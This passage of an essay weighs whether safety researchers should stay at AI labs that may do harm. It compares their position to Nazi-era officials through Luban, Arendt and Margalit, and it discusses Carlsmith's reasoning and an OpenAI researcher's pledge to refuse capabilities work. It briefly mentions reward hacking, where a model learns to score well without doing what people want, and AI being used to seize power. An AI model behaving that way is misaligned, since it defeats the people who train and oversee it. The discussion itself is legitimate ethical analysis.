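Luban accepts that Lösener may have saved many lives, but distrusts his memoir. Historians dispute its account of how he and his colleagues drafted the laws, and nobody has found the four versions. Lösener was sure that "a zealous party member" in his post would have caused untold misery. But Luban reports that many state officials favoured moderation for practical reasons, such as fear of foreign boycotts. Another career official might have argued for some of the same exemptions, so Lösener's own effect may have been smaller than he believed.

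The second lawyer, Count Helmuth James von Moltke, opposed the Nazis from the start. Before the war, his law practice helped Jews and others leave Germany. According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review each other's work, he considered emigrating but became an adviser on international law to German military intelligence. He wrote many memos urging the government to obey international law, and travelled to persuade commanders not to shoot hostages and prisoners. He also met secretly with other opponents of the regime to plan for a Germany without Hitler, and the Nazis executed him.

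Moltke felt guilty about serving the Nazi government, so he hadn't forgotten that he had chosen evil. The government didn't use his legal work to commit atrocities, whereas Lösener's became part of the persecution. Luban concludes that Arendt's position is too stark and simple. According to Jotwell, he thinks staying can be right for someone who can greatly reduce the harm, keeps her moral resolve and has room to act.

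Luban calls this room to maneuver *Spielraum*, a German word that engineers use for the play between moving parts. Lösener had plenty of it inside his ministry, where his superiors protected him, but little outside, because the party and the SS could ignore anything the ministry decided. Within weeks, Hitler ordered officials not to enforce one of Lösener's protective clauses.

Bilsky and Davidson object in *Legal Ethics in Authoritarian Legality*, a response to Luban's article, that he focuses too much on individuals and too little on the structure they worked in. A lawyer who wins an exemption may also make a persecution look orderly and lawful, which would be hard to see from his biography alone.

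### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

Luban says that officials elsewhere face a choice with the same structure, though he stresses that he isn't claiming any present government is the moral equal of the Nazis. In *Response*, Newland (2021) recognised that structure from her work as a career lawyer in the US Justice Department during the first two years of the Trump administration. Luban quotes her fear that, had she stayed, she would have become an official who wins exceptions to a terrible law and decides that those exceptions justify having worked for the regime.

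An AI lab is much further from Nazi Germany than the Justice Department is, and its staff aren't trying to hurt anyone. But a safety researcher's position there can resemble Lösener's in some ways. He could use only practical arguments, because appeals to pity would fail with Hitler. She may likewise talk about lawsuits and bad publicity when she means that people could die, and may then lose the argument whenever the risky choice is also the profitable one. Lösener also trusted written rules that his superiors could override, and Anthropic's staff learned in February 2026 that their company could drop its promise to pause.

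Complicity at a lab is less serious than it was for Moltke, because the wrong is a risk that may never cause harm and the same technology may bring large benefits. That makes staying easier to justify. But leaving is also far safer for a lab employee than it was for him. She can resign and publish her reasons in a newspaper, which he couldn't do, and she can take her evidence to legislators or work for an outside evaluator. Because she has better alternatives than he had, she needs to achieve more at the lab to justify staying.

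Lösener could also roughly count the people an exemption would cover, but a lab employee who gets a release delayed may never know whether the model would have harmed anyone. Arendt's belief that the regime would have collapsed if officials had resigned applies poorly to one lab with several competitors, though it may apply to all the labs together.

Jotwell's reviewer suspects that people deceive themselves more easily when the stakes seem lower. An official asked to draft race laws at least knows that something terrible is happening, but an engineer asked to shorten a test by two days may see nothing wrong with the request and may not remember it later as a compromise.

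### Compromises nobody should make

The philosopher Avishai Margalit takes a position between Arendt's and Luban's. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), he defends most political compromises, including unfair ones made for peace. But he rejects what he calls rotten compromises, whatever their benefits. These are agreements that establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one that systematically treats people with cruelty and humiliation. One of his examples is the 1945 Yalta agreement to send Soviet prisoners and refugees back to Stalin, many of them against their will. He does accept some dealings with cruel governments, and thinks Churchill was right to ally with Stalin against Hitler.

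Lösener's bargain was rotten by this standard, because the laws he softened established the kind of regime Margalit describes. Few compromises at an AI lab come close to meeting it. Approving a model after too little testing may be reckless, but it doesn't set up a system of cruelty. Building a tool that a government will use to find and imprison its critics might qualify, even if the employee who agreed to it got some categories of people exempted. Helping a small group use AI to seize power might also qualify.

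Margalit's test offers little guidance on the danger that worries most safety-minded staff. A model that kills everyone by accident would be worse than many inhuman regimes, but the people who released it wouldn't have agreed to cruelty or humiliation. An employee who wants absolute limits on risk has to set her own, such as never signing a safety report she believes to be false. Like Margalit's test, this limit concerns what she agrees to, so she can apply it without forecasting what happens next.

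### Working for a lab that may do more harm than good

In his essay about joining Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith argued that even if a lab does more harm than good overall, this doesn't settle whether a particular person should work there. He accepted that, as a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever an institution is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful one should expect to add to the harm. But her own work may do enough good to outweigh that harm. He knew safety-minded people at organisations he considered much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and believed they were right to be there.

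A hypothetical lab with 1,000 employees does 500 units of harm overall, an average of half a unit per employee. A tester there does the average half unit of harm by helping the company run, but prevents 5 units by finding dangers, so her net effect is 4.5 units of good.

The most serious objection is that everyone at a harmful lab might reason this way and stay, like the 100 researchers who could slow their lab only by leaving together. Arendt was asking about everyone who went along, so she and Carlsmith can both be right about the same workplace. His argument applies to an individual who can't change what her colleagues do, and is weaker for a head of safety whose whole team might follow her if she left.

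The tester's figures also assume that her good work doesn't help the lab do harm. If a cautious government customer signs a contract because of her reports, and the revenue lets the lab train its next model months earlier, she might be responsible for 6 units of harm instead of half a unit. Her net effect would then be 1 unit of harm.

Carlsmith noted that working at a harmful institution may be impermissible even if it has good results, and he didn't try to fully resolve that question. His main evidence that it can be permissible was his intuition about people he knew, including Evan Hubinger at Anthropic. Arendt would have distrusted this evidence, since officials in Germany also judged their choice by the decent colleagues who had made the same one. But Carlsmith took a direct precaution against forgetting the danger by writing down, before he started, that Anthropic might play an important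 role in human extinction and that everyone who works there should face this.

### Staying while refusing some of the work

An employee who doubts that her good work outweighs the harm can try to do less harm. In August 2026 an OpenAI researcher suggested a pledge for safety staff at AI labs. Those who took it would promise not to work on making models more capable. They would consider whether each project did more good than harm, even if the lab called it safety work, and turn it down if it didn't. They would also acknowledge that capabilities work, or work that was safety in name only, might win them promotion more easily, and commit to resisting that incentive. He later added a promise to keep in touch with people outside the labs whose opinions on safety they respected.

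The researcher said he had followed roughly these rules for his five years at OpenAI. He therefore avoided directly improving reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made models more obedient and easier to sell. Instead, he studied one of its weaknesses, which is that a model can learn to score well without doing what people want. He kept his job, so a lab will evidently sometimes tolerate such refusals.

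The debate over whether worried researchers should quit began as a reply to this pledge. The man who made the guess about slowing the field by 1 percent argued that the pledge would lead people to give up a lot of safety to avoid a small acceleration, because contributions to capabilities are easy to see and contributions to safety often aren't. He also thought that alignment depends on the details of real systems, and that anyone who avoids every contribution to capabilities will have no influence on how the labs build them. His opponent, who wanted people to leave, agreed that safety and capabilities work can't be separated, but concluded that both should slow down.

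Another participant proposed replacing the ban with an overall judgement. An employee would estimate a project's total effect, subtracting any harm from acceleration, and take it on only if it was close to the most useful thing she could do. This avoids rejecting a project that prevents 10 units of harm because it also causes 1. But as someone else pointed out, people tend to overrate the good their work does and underrate the acceleration, and a fixed rule corrects for that. An employee who usually estimates the benefit at twice its real size will accept a project that she scores at 10 units of benefit and 6 of harm, although its real benefit is only 5.

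The fixed rule seems better for work that is plainly about making models more capable, where self-deception is likely and little safety would be lost. For mixed work, such as a training method that makes models more honest and more useful, an employee has to make the estimate, though she could ask someone outside the lab to make it too.

The participants also discussed whether staff could make up for the harm they do by donating to AI safety. One guessed that an average employee would have to donate about 100 percent of her salary, because good safety work is hard to buy. Critics answered that a safety researcher who funds more safety research is repeating her original bet, and that if her donations do good, she has another reason to keep earning and do as the company asks. One critic suggested giving everything above about $100,000 to a random, ineffective charity, which would do no good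 but would remove that incentive. This is also closer to the penalty Walzer wanted for people with dirty hands.

Open refusal is different from quietly doing bad work, which some critics of OpenAI have recommended to staff who don't want to resign. An employee who refuses a project tells her managers that she objects to it, and they can reassign her without having to doubt her other work.

### When staying is defensible

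The arguments for and against compromise suggest six conditions for staying. The table gives a sign that each condition no longer holds.

| Condition for staying | Sign that it no longer holds | Argument behind it |
|---|---|---|
| She prevents serious harm that a successor probably wouldn't | Her best example is two years old, or most of her colleagues would have done the same | The doubt about how much difference Lösener made |
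| She has room to act, including over the people who make the final decision | Her own managers agree with her, and executives overrule them | Luban on *Spielraum* |
| She still regards her compromises as wrongs that need a justification | She routinely approves what she would have refused when she joined | Walzer on guilt, and Arendt on forgetting |
| She contributes little to the work she objects to and doesn't share its aim | The lab promotes her into that work, or couldn't do it without her | Lepora and Goodin on degrees of complicity |
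| The lab acts on her safety work | Executives quote her reports to defend releases but never change one because of them | The objection to Carlsmith |
| There are things she won't do, and she can refuse them openly | She has redefined one of her limits to avoid a confrontation | Margalit on rotten compromises, and the OpenAI researcher's pledge |

The conditions aren't equally important. If she has agreed to something she had sworn never to do, that is enough reason to leave, or at least to withdraw her agreement. If the lab promotes her into work she objects to, she can first try to decline the promotion. The third condition is the hardest for her to notice, because people who have forgotten that they chose an evil don't remember to check, so it is the one she most needs someone outside the lab to watch for.

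### Leaving is harder to reverse

An employee who stays this year can still leave next year, but if she resigns in protest, the lab may never take her back. If she is unsure, this seems to favour staying until she knows more. Carlsmith made a similar argument for joining Anthropic. He wasn't confident that it was the best place for him, but he thought it was likely enough to be worth finding out.

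Suppose, with invented figures, that an employee who stays will do either 6 units of good or 4 units of harm a year, with equal probability, and will find out which after a year. Leaving does 2 units of good a year, or 4 over two years. If she stays for the first year, she can expect to do 1 unit of good in it. In the second year she will either stay and do 6 units or leave and do 2, an average of 4. The total is 5, so staying for the first year is better than leaving now.

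This assumes that she will leave if the news is bad. A year of salary, friendships and small compromises may have changed what she counts as bad news. If there is only a 50 percent chance that she would leave, the second year is worth 2.5 on average and the total drops to 3.5, so she should leave now. Waiting is better only if she is at least two-thirds sure that she would leave after bad news. Lösener asked to leave after he learned the worst, but he was still in his job a year later.

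Waiting can also close off other options. An employee who resigns after a dangerous release can't undo her part in it. While she waits, legislators may also pass a law without hearing from her. People who leave quietly can sometimes return, as several researchers who moved between labs have done. If her lab allows it, she could take a few months' unpaid leave to work at an outside evaluator and see what she could achieve there and how the lab manages without her.
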